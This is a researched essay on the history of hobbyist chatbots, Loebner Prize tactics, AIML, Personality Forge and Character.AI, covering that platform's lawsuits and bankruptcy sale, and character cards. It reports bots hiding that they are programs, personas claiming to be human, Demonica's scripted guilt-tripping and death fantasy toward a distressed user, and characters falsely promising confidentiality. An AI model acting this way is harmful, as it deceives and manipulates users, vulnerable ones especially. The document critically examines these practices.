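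Suppose five judges rank eight terminals from 1, the least human, to 8. They give a program 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6, and a person 2, 3, 3, 7 and 8. The program wins with a median of 4 to the person's 3, even though two judges put the person at or near the top. A program could therefore win the grand prize because a person made a poor impression. No program had won it by 2019.

Judges sometimes mistook people for computers. Cynthia Clay, a writer who answered the questions on Shakespeare in 1991, was ranked the most human of all, but two judges thought she was a computer, probably because she knew so much. One of the judges, Rose-Ann San Martino, told Seibel that she could recognize programs because they repeated answers and didn't address the question.

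A bot that said it was a computer would have lost at once, so any serious entrant had to conceal what it was. Michael Mauldin added a contest mode to Julia for this reason.

### How HeX won

Jason Hutchens thought the contest was badly designed and set out to show this by writing a winning program in a single month, February 1996. His program, HeX, won that April. Hutchens had prepared by reading the transcripts of every earlier contest. He concluded that nothing exposed a program more than repeating itself word for word, so he made sure HeX never did.

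When HeX had no prepared answer, it turned the judge's words into a vague remark. If a judge asked, "What is a glooble?", it might reply, "I don't know what a glooble is". Hutchens wrote hundreds of templates for such replies so that judges would be slow to notice the method. Another part of the program detected trick questions, such as sums and nonsense words, and answered them with a joke. Judges could see each message as it was being typed, so Hutchens had to simulate a person's typing speed, pauses and mistakes.

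HeX's builder modelled the persona on himself to keep its answers consistent. HeX said its name was Jason, it came from Perth in Western Australia and the cold weather had been a shock. Other builders chose characters with an excuse for knowing little. Thomas Whalen's entry in 1995 was Joe, a barely literate night cleaner who never read newspapers and missed evening television because he was at work. At a separate contest in 2014, a bot posing as a 13-year-old boy convinced a third of the judges that it was human. Its builder, Vladimir Veselov, explained that a boy of 13 is "not too old to know everything", as Pereira, Coheur and colleagues report in *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2019).

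Provoking the judges also helped. Hutchens had read an article by a journalist who took part as one of the humans in 1994 and was rated the most human. The journalist, who had been irritable and openly rude to the judges, attributed the result to showing emotion. PC Therapist, the winning program in 1995, began one conversation by telling the judge "i think you're cute" and asking to get together later. Joe the cleaner swore at a judge who seemed to doubt his honesty. The judges agreed that Joe had the clearest personality, but he lost. Whalen believed that judges would forgive a program for changing the subject but not for admitting "I don't know".

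Hutchens finished his account before the contest. It is good evidence of what he built and why, but nobody tested HeX with and without each trick to see which ones mattered.

### Arguments over the contest

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, called the contest an "obnoxious and unproductive annual publicity campaign" and offered $100 to anyone who could get Loebner to stop it. Loebner answered that the contest would end when somebody won the grand prize, so Minsky would owe the winner $100 and was therefore a co-sponsor.

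The computer scientist Stuart Shieber made a more useful objection, arguing that a prize encourages progress when its goal is clear and only just beyond current technology. Hutchens thought the Loebner Prize failed on both counts, so it attracted tricks that could win the next contest rather than serious research. He also complained that judges had too little time at each terminal and that typing speed had nothing to do with language. The AI researcher Hector Levesque objected to the premise because he thought a program should be able to show intelligence without deceiving anyone. He and two colleagues proposed a reading test whose questions each had two possible answers, designed so that evasive answers would not help.

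Loebner defended the contest by saying it would advance AI and measure the state of the art. Hutchens conceded that it had drawn in "bedroom programmers" and revived some of the excitement of the 1960s, and mendicott credits Loebner with keeping the craft going while AI was out of favour. Pereira and colleagues go further and argue that such competitions contributed strongly to the main advances in chatbots.

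HeX is strong evidence for the critics, since a contest that one person could win with a month's work was not measuring much intelligence. But the prize did give scattered hobbyists a deadline, an audience and a reason to compare methods. It was worse for their customs, because it rewarded them for hiding that a bot was a bot and for steering people's emotions, and gave no credit for being useful or truthful.

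### A.L.I.C.E. and a language for writing personas

Richard Wallace's A.L.I.C.E., also called Alicebot, was the ancestor of a great many hobbyist bots. Its replies are in AIML, the Artificial Intelligence Markup Language, which pairs each pattern a person might type with a template for the reply. These two pairs would work in any standard AIML bot once the usual opening and closing tags were around them:

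```
<category>
  <pattern>ARE YOU A ROBOT</pattern>
  <template>Yes, I am a program called <bot name="name"/>.</template>
</category>

<category>
  <pattern>ARE YOU REALLY *</pattern>
  <template><srai>ARE YOU <star/></srai></template>
</category>
```

If a person types "Are you really a robot?", the AIML software puts the sentence into capitals and drops the question mark. The result matches the pattern "ARE YOU REALLY *", with the asterisk standing for "A ROBOT". The template for that pattern contains no reply, but its "srai" tag sends a shorter sentence, "ARE YOU A ROBOT", back to be matched again. This sentence matches another pattern, and the bot answers, "Yes, I am a program called Wren," taking the name from a list of facts that the builder has filled in.

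A builder can send dozens of phrasings of a question to the same reply in this way, so a single line may determine whether the bot says it is a program. If the builder changes that line to "No, I am a retired ferry captain", the bot gives that false answer to every phrasing. Anyone who can open the file can check which answer the builder chose.

Beginners could build on the files that make up A.L.I.C.E.'s conversation, which were free to download, as the code for Mauldin's Colin had been. Wallace's guide for new builders listed default lines for the personality, including "I always put others before myself". Cho (2007) called Alicebot "non-emotional" and wrote an emotional model for it as a master's project.

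Wallace and two co-authors maintained that people with no computing expertise could use AIML. Bruce Wilcox, who had created a rival language called ChatScript, replied that AIML was hard to read and that mistakes were hard to trace because it fed sentences back into itself. Both sides had a stake in the question, but many people apparently managed at least to start building a bot. In July 2017 Pandorabots, a company that hosted AIML bots, claimed more than 225,000 builders, 280,000 bots and 3 billion interactions, though many of those bots may have been unfinished. Character.AI and other language-model sites later operated on a larger scale, but Pandorabots had already shown that people could write personas without running a server if a company hosted the bots for them.

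Some builders thought of themselves more as authors than programmers. Juergen Pirner, who won the Loebner Prize in 2003, held that a bot's failures were the fault of its author rather than its engine, a demanding standard that no one could enforce.

Rollo Carpenter's Jabberwacky saved what people typed and reused it in other conversations. In *Territorial Violence and Design, 1950-2010*, Windle (2011) prints a chat from December 2004 in which Jabberwacky told her, "Guns will be your death." She could not tell whether the line came from its programming or from an earlier visitor. The bot then said it was being obtuse. Windle felt contempt more than fear, but she was a researcher who had come to study such replies.

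### Choosing lines that kept people talking

Windle questioned builders on Robitron, a Yahoo discussion group that included Wallace, Carpenter and several other contest entrants. When she asked how their bots started conversations, Wallace told her that he had compared about 200 opening lines in an earlier version of A.L.I.C.E. by the length of the conversations that followed. "What's your favourite movie?" was the best, and a question about the causes of the First World War was one of the worst. Carpenter let his program choose its opening lines, and it came to favour those that people answered most often.

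These builders selected parts of a persona by how well each part held people's attention. A long conversation is not necessarily a pleasant one, though. A question about films is harmless, but the man at Drake University stayed for an hour and a half because MGonz insulted him.

One ELIZA-style bot that Windle tried opened with an obscene insult and displayed it as if she had typed it. Its anonymous builder never answered her messages. Members of Robitron could discuss such behaviour but could not stop it on somebody else's website.

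### People who abused the bots

In June 2008 Robitron's members discussed what to do about users who swore at their bots. Jeremy Gardiner raised it as a technical problem, since a bot that learned from them would turn "sour and aggressive". Others were upset by what they read in their logs, and some found it too distressing to continue. Robby Garner, who had won the Loebner Prize twice, wrote that people used the bots to exercise their dark side, and Noel Bush said he would rather people cursed at a bot than at him.

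Tom Joyce outlined a method of enforcement in which a site could require registration, search its records for swearing, and warn persistent offenders that it could trace their internet addresses and might exclude them. David Hamill pointed out that European data protection law restricted storing such details, and suggested registering with the authorities to comply. Joyce described his scheme as hypothetical, and there is no sign that anyone on the list adopted it.

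The Loebner Prize did have a rule, which Huma Shah posted to the same discussion. It told the 2008 judges not to abuse the systems, warned them that developers could see their internet addresses, and asked them to end the conversation if they became frustrated. The organisers could enforce the rule because they chose the judges, but it is not known whether they ever had to. The rule covered only the judges, although programs had propositioned judges and sworn at them in 1995.

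Joyce also searched the logs of his own Alicebot for the word "fuck". In 26,765 entries, people had used it 309 times and the bot 65 times. Windle concluded that swearing took up more of the builders' attention than its frequency justified. But the search covered only one word on one bot, and would miss most threats and many sexual remarks. Even rare vicious conversations can also distress the person who has to read them.

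### Who read the conversations

The Robitron builders discussed whether they could bear to read their logs and whether they could legally store addresses, but in Windle's account of the thread, they did not discuss whether users knew anyone was reading. An AIML author had a practical reason to read the logs, because they showed which remarks the bot had failed to answer and where it needed new patterns.

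Personality Forge, another hosting site, advertises this access on its current home page, *AI Chatbot Platform*, which invites builders to "check out your bot's conversations, emotions, and memories". By its own count, the site has 28,000 builders and 33,000 chatbots. The builder may be a stranger to the user and answerable only to the site.

Pereira and colleagues describe the "immense amount of collected interactions" as the chatbot community's main asset and suggest using them, after some validation, to train newer systems. They don't mention asking permission from the people who typed them. Builders of scripted bots had access to users' conversations. In June 2026, developers of small companion sites could still read users' private chats, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026).

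### Emotion scores on Personality Forge

Unlike A.L.I.C.E., bots on Personality Forge had a changing attitude to each person. The best description of how this worked comes from the builder of Demonica, a persona he had been developing for about 15 years. He explained it in two threads on a forum for users of the FreeBSD operating system, *AI* and a later one, where his posts now carry the name Deleted member 30996.

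Demonica's builder gave keywords positive or negative scores. A greeting such as "hi, sweetiepie" had a high positive score, so Demonica responded to it warmly. The site also stored topics from each conversation and a level for the bot's relationship with each user, and the builder could look up and change both. If a user felt that Demonica had grown fond of them, this was the result of a tally that the builder could raise or lower without telling them.

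Another forum member objected that Demonica's smileys rewarded people for pleasing it and punished them for failing to. The builder replied that the smileys only showed its emotional reaction, and volunteered that it manipulated people in other ways. Demonica was a demon, the Queen of the Land of the Dead, and its purpose was to persuade people to join it there. One of its skills was "turning on the tears" to make a user feel guilty. The builder had posted a transcript in which a distressed user begged it not to be sad.

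This is plainly emotional manipulation, by a persona that never claimed to be human. He wrote that Demonica would try to make people see their lives as meaningless and think they would be better off with it among the dead. A user could satisfy it by saying "I join", and he presented it all as gothic role-play. He mentions no objection from Personality Forge, but this does not show that the site had no rule or that it had approved the script.

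He was proud that Demonica responded to unwanted sexual advances with extreme violence in the story. He regarded this as a lesson in acceptable behaviour, and reported that some users learned it and the others left. The builder wrote this rule and the bot enforced it. There are no figures for how many people it deterred, and some may have enjoyed provoking the bot.

It is unclear how Personality Forge's or Pandorabots' terms covered sexual content or children in these years, or whether anyone enforced them. The terms mattered because the same tools served very different audiences. Wallace's list of uses for a chatbot included adult entertainment, language teaching and toys, and Personality Forge now offers a persona called Talking Teddy alongside bartender and god characters from its community.

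The builder also felt a father's pride in Demonica. He was touched to read on its profile page, in a line he had not written, that it was thinking about him telling it how much he loved it. The site was often down for maintenance, so he kept a copy of the script. He could have converted the script to AIML, but he thought the result "would and wouldn't" be Demonica, because Personality Forge's engine sometimes replaced his replies with its own and he could not save that behaviour.

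### Sounding human and claiming to be human

In June 2021 Demonica competed against two other bots, Frizella and Kuki, in the Online Turing Test, a small public competition. Frizella was also from Personality Forge. Steve Worswick had developed Kuki, formerly Mitsuku, on Pandorabots, and it had won the Loebner Prize five times. According to Deleted member 30996 in *The Online Turing Test*, Frizella won, the organisers disqualified Kuki for not being online long enough, and Demonica came last.

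He blamed the low score on Demonica's openness about being a demon. In his view, a Turing test should judge whether a bot's replies resemble a human's, and the Loebner Prize had corrupted this into a test of whether the bot pretended to be human. The distinction is useful for persona sites, because a bot can be quick, funny and warm without denying that it is a program. A contest could have rewarded these qualities on their own.

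It is less convincing as an explanation of the result. Another forum member found Demonica's replies obviously canned, and Demonica's builder was quarrelling with Worswick at the time. The builder complained that Worswick had once tested Demonica's intelligence by asking what colour a red ball was. Worswick's side of the dispute appears only in the builder's retelling.

### Replies to someone in distress

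During the competition, Demonica's builder talked to Kuki under another name and told it he was crying. Kuki asked what was wrong. When he said it had hurt his feelings, it replied, "Pah! You are too sensitive," and said it had been joking. He repeated the complaint in slightly different words and got this reply 14 times. Once he mistyped "you" as "ou", and Kuki said it was sorry to hear that and asked if "ou" was all right, apparently because it had processed the typo as a third person's name.

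The user was not in distress and was trying to trap Kuki in a loop, so the conversation doesn't show how often the reply hurt anyone. It does show the weakness of a hand-written reply, which goes to everyone whose words fit the pattern, so a line that suits a joking teenager also reaches someone who is really crying. But Worswick could have fixed this one by rewriting a sentence, and everyone after that would have received the better version.

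He then told Demonica the same thing. It held him, said that it loved him and promised never to hurt him "like the others". A few replies later it told him that he would find an end to his pain in the Land of the Dead. Both scripts failed him. Kuki brushed him off, while Demonica offered the comfort he might have wanted but led him from there into a fantasy about death. Neither suggested that he talk to another person.

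The builder also wrote that several users had called Demonica "Mommy", which puzzled him. Such remarks are weak evidence of attachment, since he chose which ones to report and some of the users were probably playing along. There seems to be no record of these builders agreeing on how to deal with a user who fell in love or talked about suicide.

In January 2006 Chris McKinstry, a builder whose software had gone into one edition of A.L.I.C.E., posted a suicide note to the Robitron list. Other members tried to reach him and alerted the authorities in Chile, where he lived, but he died. They mourned him on the list, asked each other what they could have done, and left his message in the archive. They were able to act because he had written to people who knew him by name and read the message the same day. If he had typed it to a scripted bot, the bot would have matched it to a template, and its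 builder might have found it in the log weeks later.

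## Character.AI: millions of user-made personas on one company's servers

Personality Forge counts 33,000 chatbots on its site. Character.AI, which the former Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded in 2021, has about 18 million, according to *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026). A builder writes a short description of a character, and the company's own language model produces nearly everything the character says. Because Character.AI both hosts the personas and supplies the model, it has more control over them than most early hosts had over their bots. It also stores the conversations. In October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy and offered the conversations for sale with the rest of the business.

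### Making and publishing a character

Suppose someone wants to publish Wren, the retired ferry captain, on Character.AI:

1. The builder types a name and a greeting, which is the message that opens each conversation with Wren. These are the only compulsory fields.
2. The builder can add a tagline that helps people find the character, a description of up to 500 characters, and a definition of up to 32,000, which leaves room for a long backstory.
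3. The builder chooses who can see Wren. The default setting is public. An unlisted character is open only to people who have the link, and a private one only to its builder.
4. A user opens the chat and reads the greeting, and the model composes Wren's replies from then on.

Most builders write very little about their characters. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2026) found that only 33 per cent of characters had a long description and 4 per cent a definition. Without either, the model has to generate the character from a name and a greeting.

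This leaves builders with limited control. Kieserman and colleagues report that builders experiment with the form to work out how each field affects the replies, and that some use the greeting to warn users that they cannot fully control what the character will say. Detailed instructions do not always help. In Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026), *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, a 13-year-old complains that characters keep getting jealous whatever their descriptions say, and another young user complains that a character in a wheelchair will still walk and run.

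Juergen Pirner's principle that a bot's failures are its author's fault is hard to apply to Character.AI. Kieserman and colleagues found that when a character misbehaved, Reddit users blamed careless builders, the company, or whoever was chatting with it. Some thought that characters picked up bad behavior from other people's chats, as Tay had. Character.AI says it trains its models on users' conversations, but this does not mean that one person's chat changes how a particular character responds to the next person.

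The company has the strongest controls. It can change the model for every character at once, block replies and remove characters. It also checks what builders type against a list of forbidden words. Kieserman and colleagues confirmed that this check existed, but they found a character described as a "pedophile", and it was still on the site several months after they reported it. This character should have been easy to catch, though a single case is little evidence about moderation across millions of characters.

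Character.AI also used characters to bring people back. Blake and colleagues describe emails from new characters that encouraged users to try more of the library. Darius Kazemi wrote his etiquette for builders, but here the company hosting the characters arranged the unsolicited messages.

### What builders make

Two surveys covered public characters, and Lee and Joseph's analysed more text. Their software collected characters between July 2024 and January 2025. It started with the builders featured on the home page, moved on to the people those builders followed, and repeated the process. It saved up to five random characters from each builder, about three million in total. Lee and Joseph analysed 2,135,118 English greetings of more than 50 letters.

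Many of the characters come from existing fiction. To find them, Lee and Joseph looked for names that tended to appear together in greetings and used language models to match those names to a series, game or celebrity. A strict version of the test linked 25.5 per cent of the greetings to a fandom, and a looser version linked 53.8 per cent. Characters based on real people, mainly K-pop singers, online celebrities and athletes, accounted for about 2.2 billion interactions.

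A character called Psychologist was among the ten most used in the sample, with 197 million interactions. Its greeting, "Hello, I'm a Psychologist. What brings you here today?", would have suited ELIZA's DOCTOR script. In another group of greetings, someone finds the user self-harming and comforts them. Lee and Joseph point out that a company can easily put a warning on such a greeting, but that the rest of the conversation is hard to control.

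Two graduate students who did not know the purpose of the task each read 300 greetings and judged how the greetings portrayed the user. They judged the user to be less powerful than the other characters in 42.8 per cent of cases and more powerful in 16.8 per cent. They judged the user more feminine in 33.3 per cent and less feminine in 9.7 per cent.

About 48,000 characters, or 1.6 per cent of the sample, accounted for over 80 per cent of interactions. A company could have people check that many descriptions by hand, but this would reveal little about what the characters say in conversation.

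Kieserman and colleagues collected descriptions of 5,761,412 characters between April and August 2025. They closely read and coded 1,468 of the most popular English-language ones and 1,000 chosen at random.

| What the description contains | Popular characters | Random characters |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship with the user, or a hint of one | 63% | 51% |
| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
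| Obsessive or possessive attachment | 18% | 9% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| A character from an existing fandom | 39% | 57% |

Most characters with a stated gender were male. Typical examples were a pop star who employs the user as an assistant and a mafia boss who will kill for his spouse. Kieserman and colleagues conclude that people mostly use such characters for short romantic or adventure stories, and that laws written with a long-term artificial partner in mind may miss this. Their evidence is indirect, because both surveys cover what builders wrote and include no conversations, so they can't show whether people return to the same character over a long period.

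The possessive characters complicate any rule against emotional manipulation. A user who picks a jealous boyfriend from a list has asked for jealous lines, much as the reader of a romance novel has. His sulking is part of the story if the user's character danced with somebody else, but if he sulks because the user wants to log off and go to bed, he pressures the real user, and the company benefits from the extra time. A builder's description seldom determines which kind of sulking the model will produce.

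Neither team asked builders before copying their work, though they took more care than the people who published chat logs around 2000. Both teams collected only public or unlisted material. Lee and Joseph avoided quoting characters with fewer than 50,000 interactions, and Kieserman and colleagues reworded Reddit posts so that nobody could find the originals by searching.

### What users complain about

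Kieserman and colleagues also read 2,078 posts from seven Reddit communities. A small group of users objected that characters turned conversations sexual without invitation, sometimes in stories about families. Many more, including people who were following the rules, complained that the company's filters were too strict, cutting off replies halfway or blocking a kiss. The filters also did not reliably stop people who broke the rules. Users traded workarounds and posted screenshots to prove that they had succeeded.

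Kieserman and colleagues warn that stricter filters may also lead users to move to less regulated sites. They mention JanitorAI as another site that hosts user-made characters.

Some Reddit users called themselves addicted. Several posted screen-time screenshots showing as many as 19 hours a day on Character.AI. One person had averaged almost seven hours a day hoping to feel less lonely, but felt lonelier. Another was grateful that the site had helped them move away from addictions that did real harm. Kieserman and colleagues found these posts partly by searching for the word "addict" and partly in a community devoted to the subject, so they show what heavy use can be like but not how common it is.

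### Young users as builders

Blake and colleagues studied introductions posted by 4,172 newcomers to Character.AI's official server on Discord, a group chat service. Half said they were 13 to 17 years old, about 17 per cent said they were adults, and a third gave no age. Another 22 people said they were under 13, below the site's minimum age. These were unusually keen users whose ages nobody had checked, so the proportions do not apply to everyone on Character.AI.

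At least 59 per cent of the minors had created a character. They made annoying younger sisters, a travelling theatre troupe, copies of themselves, and "comfort" characters for exam nerves or a house move. Most builders of earlier chatbots were students and adults who could program. On Character.AI, a rule that holds builders responsible for a persona's behaviour would often apply to a 14-year-old who had filled in two boxes.

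Blake and colleagues then read a small sample of 148 posts by minors more closely. Several posters described unwanted romance, including advances from adult characters toward the teenage characters the posters were playing. One suggested that a bot should ask for consent before starting a romance. Others were frustrated that the filters blocked a dragon attacking a village, or that a villain would suddenly refuse to do anything wicked.

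The Discord users were themselves cautious about age. In March 2025 some of them organised a poll on the youngest age at which someone should use Character.AI unsupervised. Of about 4,000 voters, 57 per cent chose 17, the highest of the ages Blake and colleagues list, and only 6 per cent chose 13, the company's minimum age outside Europe.

### Characters that say they are human

Character.AI displays a notice in the chat window saying that the character is an AI and not a real person, but the character may claim to be human. In November 2026 the law scholar Andelka Phillips asked chatbots on several sites if they were human, and published the replies through the Foundation for Information Policy Research, a British think tank. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips reports that a Character.AI persona playing a time-travelling woman answered, "Yes, I am. Why do you ask?" A character playing Oscar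 Wilde replied, "I am quite human, I assure you."

Other companies' chatbots varied in whether they claimed to be human. Pi said plainly that it was an AI. On the companion site Nastia, one chatbot said it had no body and another claimed to be "fully flesh and blood". The handful of conversations Phillips printed show that characters still claim to be human, but are too few to estimate how often. The contradictory answers on Nastia also suggest that users cannot rely on every character on a site to give the same answer.

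Someone who opens a chat with Oscar Wilde presumably knows that Wilde is dead. They chose him from a list, and the notice is on the screen. If the character broke off to explain that it was a language model, it would spoil the scene without telling them anything new. Lee and Joseph note that researchers who test role-playing models treat staying in character as a measure of quality, and the young people who complained about soft-hearted villains would agree.

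This is a good defence of Wilde, but it assumes the question is part of the story. Julia could not tell whether Barry was joking or serious when he asked the same thing. A language model has much more information to judge from, but it can still misjudge a lonely or confused person who really wants to know. That person may also have stopped noticing a line of text that appears in every chat.

Characters also make promises about the real world. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a "therapist" character, tested by two consumer groups, which promised that anything the user shared "stays just between you and me". According to *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026), a Justice Department filing records a similar exchange, in which the chatbot called itself "a safe, confidential space" and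 said it would share nothing without permission. But the company kept these conversations on its servers and was about to sell them, and a notice that the character is an AI does not correct the promise.

When a user asks whether a character is human, who can read the chat, or whether a therapist character has a licence, Character.AI could display a true answer in its own name beside the reply, while the character stays in role. The company's filters already interrupt conversations for other reasons. A builder could ask for honest answers in a character's definition, but only the company can add the same note to every chat.

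### From the first lawsuit to the age limit

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024. In his last weeks he spent a great deal of time talking to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI that year. Her complaint alleged that the chatbot was emotionally manipulative, drew her son into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Blake and colleagues point out that he had been playing a character himself, not talking to one of the site's psychologist characters. So warnings only on therapist characters would not have reached him.

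Other families sued, alleging that the company's chatbots encouraged children to harm themselves. Many of the complaints about blocked stories began when Character.AI tightened its filters in response. In late October 2025 it announced a ban on open-ended conversations with characters for users under 18, starting 25 November. It planned to offer them tools for making videos and stories instead. The company called the measures "more conservative than our peers" in a statement quoted by Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

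It is not clear how well the limit worked. Blake and colleagues judged that a child could easily sign up with a false age, but they collected their data before the change. Carlo Wood's IRC bot had the same problem in the 1990s.

Character.AI settled several of the families' lawsuits in January 2026 (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Jones dates the dismissal of Garcia's case to October. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Setzer's death, and the claims about what it did to him remain allegations.

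Kentucky's attorney general has also sued, alleging that Character.AI failed to get parents' consent for children under 13, used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model, and concealed this use. The company's documentation confirms the narrower point that it trains on users' conversations and that this data may contain personal information. In 2026, Character.AI said it was improving its monitoring of conversations and directing users who mentioned suicide to sources of help.

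### Selling the platform and its conversations

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 allows a company to sell its assets under court supervision to pay its debts. Disney made the opening bid for some of the assets, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). By then the site had 12 million monthly users, according to the Justice Department filing, and they typically spent two hours a day on it.

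State attorneys general objected almost immediately, and in mid-October forty of them asked the court to protect users in any sale (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026). They set nine conditions, but Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's draft contract included none of them.

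On 14 November Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company that had existed for one day, as the opening bidder for the app and its users' accounts, with an offer of $10 million in cash. Character.AI asked to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge approved the bidder only after the company named the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the proposed agreement would neither have required the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections nor limited how it could use the data. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the deal also depended on a court order that would move the chats without asking users for consent again.

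By late November the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia. The records cover more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*, lists what the states say is in them:

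- private chats, some of them sexually explicit and some with "therapist" characters about self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts
- users' profiles and IP addresses
- risk scores that the company had given to users it flagged.

The states argue that the sale would break the law and the company's privacy policy, which promised, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy as a whole "ambiguous" because other parts suggested that the company could sell at least some chat histories. On 18 November, an independent privacy ombudsman was appointed to review the sale, as Oregon's attorney general had sought (Nguyen, 2026, *Keeping Kids Safe*).

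Character.AI announced the auction's outcome on 2 December, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the platform, including its brand, apps and AI models, with a bid of more than $32 million. About $24.7 million of this is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney bid $20 million for certain legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property. As of 5 December the court had approved neither sale but had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. The company expected to complete both deals around the end of the month.

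As a concession, Character.AI also said in the announcement that it would not transfer the accounts of users under 18, or any associated data, to Smirks and Pangs. This at least partly meets one of the states' main demands, but the announcement does not say whether the company will delete those records or keep them. It also refers to "under-18 users", whereas the states had asked the court to protect chats that people wrote when they were minors. The company's promise may not cover someone who confided in a character at 16 and has since turned 18, or a child who gave a false age.

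Adult users' conversations would still move to the new owner. Character.AI denies that this is a sale to a data buyer and says people need their records to keep using their accounts, characters and chat histories. The transfer benefits users who are attached to a character, because deleting the history would erase much of the relationship. But a chat history may also be what a user most wants to keep from a stranger. The company could ask each adult whether to transfer or delete theirs, which would take longer and might lower the price.

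Keeping minors' chats out of the sale may not remove them from the product. Jones explains that a model can retain personal information from its training, and that deleting the original conversations does not show that the information is gone from the model. The states also asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data from the sale, citing cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had ordered companies to destroy such models. One case, in 2022, involved a weight-loss app that had collected information from children under 13. Character.AI's announcement lists its AI models among the assets that Smirks and Pangs will receive.

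## Character cards and open-weight models: Chub AI, JanitorAI and small companion sites

On Character.AI, one company runs the site, supplies the model and stores the conversations. Elsewhere, people may download a character's description from one site, open it in someone else's program, and connect that program to a model from a third source. A rule that one of these parties adopts may not affect the others.

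### What a character card contains

A character card is a file that holds a persona's description, opening message and sample dialogue. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, lists the common formats in the glossary of its 2025 study *Character Flaws*: JSON (plain text with labelled fields) and PNG (an image format). A PNG card looks like an ordinary portrait of the character, but the image file also contains the card's text.

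Wren, the retired ferry captain, would fit into a simple card with six fields:

| Field | What the builder writes |
|---|---|
| Name | Wren |
| Description | A retired ferry captain of 71 who ran the same crossing for 38 years. Lives above the old ticket office. |
| Personality | Gruff, generous, bad at birthdays |
| Scenario | The user has just missed the last ferry, and Wren is locking up. |
| First message | "Four minutes late. Kettle's on, if you're stopping." |
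| Sample dialogue | A passenger asks about the fog, and Wren says he has seen thicker at breakfast. |

The user opens the card in a chat program such as SillyTavern, which has no language model of its own. The conversation then works like this:

1. The program displays Wren's first message, and the user types an answer.
2. The program places the text of the card ahead of the conversation so far and sends everything to a model.
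3. The model composes Wren's next line, and the program displays it.
4. When the user answers, the program sends the card again, because the model does not remember it from one reply to the next.

If a conversation grows too long for the model, the program usually drops the oldest messages and keeps the character description. Wren may therefore forget what the user said last month but stay gruff.

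Builders can also attach a lorebook, a list of keywords with a piece of background for each. If Wren's lorebook has an entry for "Margaret", the program adds "The *Margaret* was Wren's first ferry" to the model's prompt when somebody mentions that name. ELIZA also looked up keywords, but it used them to choose reply templates, whereas a lorebook only gives the model extra background.

The user can rent a model from a company or run an open-weight model on their own computer. With a rented model, the program sends the text over the internet to the company, which charges for the replies and can refuse to produce them. With a local model, the conversation stays on the user's computer.

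### Who can remove what

Suppose Wren's builder uploads the card to a sharing site, and the site later deletes it. Nobody can download Wren from that site any more, but anyone who already has the file can keep using it or upload it elsewhere. The file opens without contacting the site, so the site cannot recall it. Similarly, Michael Mauldin could not take back the robots that hobbyists had made from his free code.

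| Who acts | What they can do | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Card-sharing site | Delete the card and ban its builder | Every downloaded copy |
| Maker of the chat program | Change or withdraw new versions | Versions that people have installed |
| Company that rents out a model | Refuse a reply or close a customer's account | The card, which works with other models |
| Site that distributes models | Delete a model | Every downloaded copy of the model |

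A sharing site that also runs the chats, such as Chub AI or JanitorAI, can stop them. When somebody uses a downloaded card with a local model, nobody listed in the table can interrupt the conversation.

### Chub AI and the fan-fiction archive

Chub AI, short for Character Hub, opened in March 2023. Its founder, who goes by Lore, told Weiss and Sternlicht that he started it because Character.AI would not "allow certain things" (*Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions*, 2024). At first, users could only upload scenarios and try other people's. In July 2023, Chub added its own chat service, built on Meta's open-weight model Llama 2, with subscriptions from $5 a month. By January 2024, Lore put Chub's annual revenue at more than $1 million.

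Lore said he did not moderate users' role-play prompts, though he claimed to moderate the accompanying pictures "heavily". Weiss and Sternlicht still found many sexually explicit cartoons, some depicting child characters, and more than 500 scenarios for sexual role-play with children. Asked about his legal liability, Lore compared the site to Archive of Our Own, a fan-fiction library more than 15 years old that he said had faced the same problems for decades.

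The comparison is partly fair. Both sites hold text written by strangers, often about characters from existing fiction, and both use tags so people know what they are opening. But a moderator can check what a story contains because its author finishes it before posting, while a card only gives directions for a scene that the model and the user produce later.

In October 2025 Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, required Chub, Character.AI and two other companion services to explain how they had protected children between July and September. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* summarises their answers. By 2025 Chub's terms prohibited using the service to generate child sexual abuse material. If Chub detected such an image in a user's uploads, it removed the image, reported it to the authorities and deleted the account.

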